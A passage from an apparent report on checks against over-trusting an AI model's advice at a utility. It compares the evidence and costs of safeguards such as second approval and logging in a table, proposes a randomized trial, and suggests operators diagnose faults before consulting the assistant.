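| Show sources | Plausible, but the AI's notes did not help the nursing students | Reading time, and false reassurance if nobody opens the links |
| Take a separate measurement | Indirect, from students who weighed a computer against gauges sensibly when they saw both | Labour and delay |
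| Get a second person's approval | Mixed, mostly from hospitals | Time, and a formality if the approver only signs |
| Keep a log | Plausible, with no direct test | Storage and possible surveillance |
| Score the advice | Experiments support prompt feedback, but not feedback that arrives months later | A perfect record may win too much trust |

No published trial appears to have tested the whole sequence. A utility could run one fairly cheaply by sending a randomly chosen half of its routine recommendations through the sequence and the rest through its usual review. It could then compare how many bad recommendations got through under each method, how many good ones staff rejected, and how many hours each method took.

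Operators can't wait for laboratory results during a live fault, but they could still keep the most important part of the order by reading the panel, saying what they think is wrong and starting the written procedure before anyone consults the assistant. If its answer then disagrees with theirs, they have a reason to check another instrument. If they don't have time even for that, they can't check the assistant's advice either, and the procedure and interlocks have to provide the protection.
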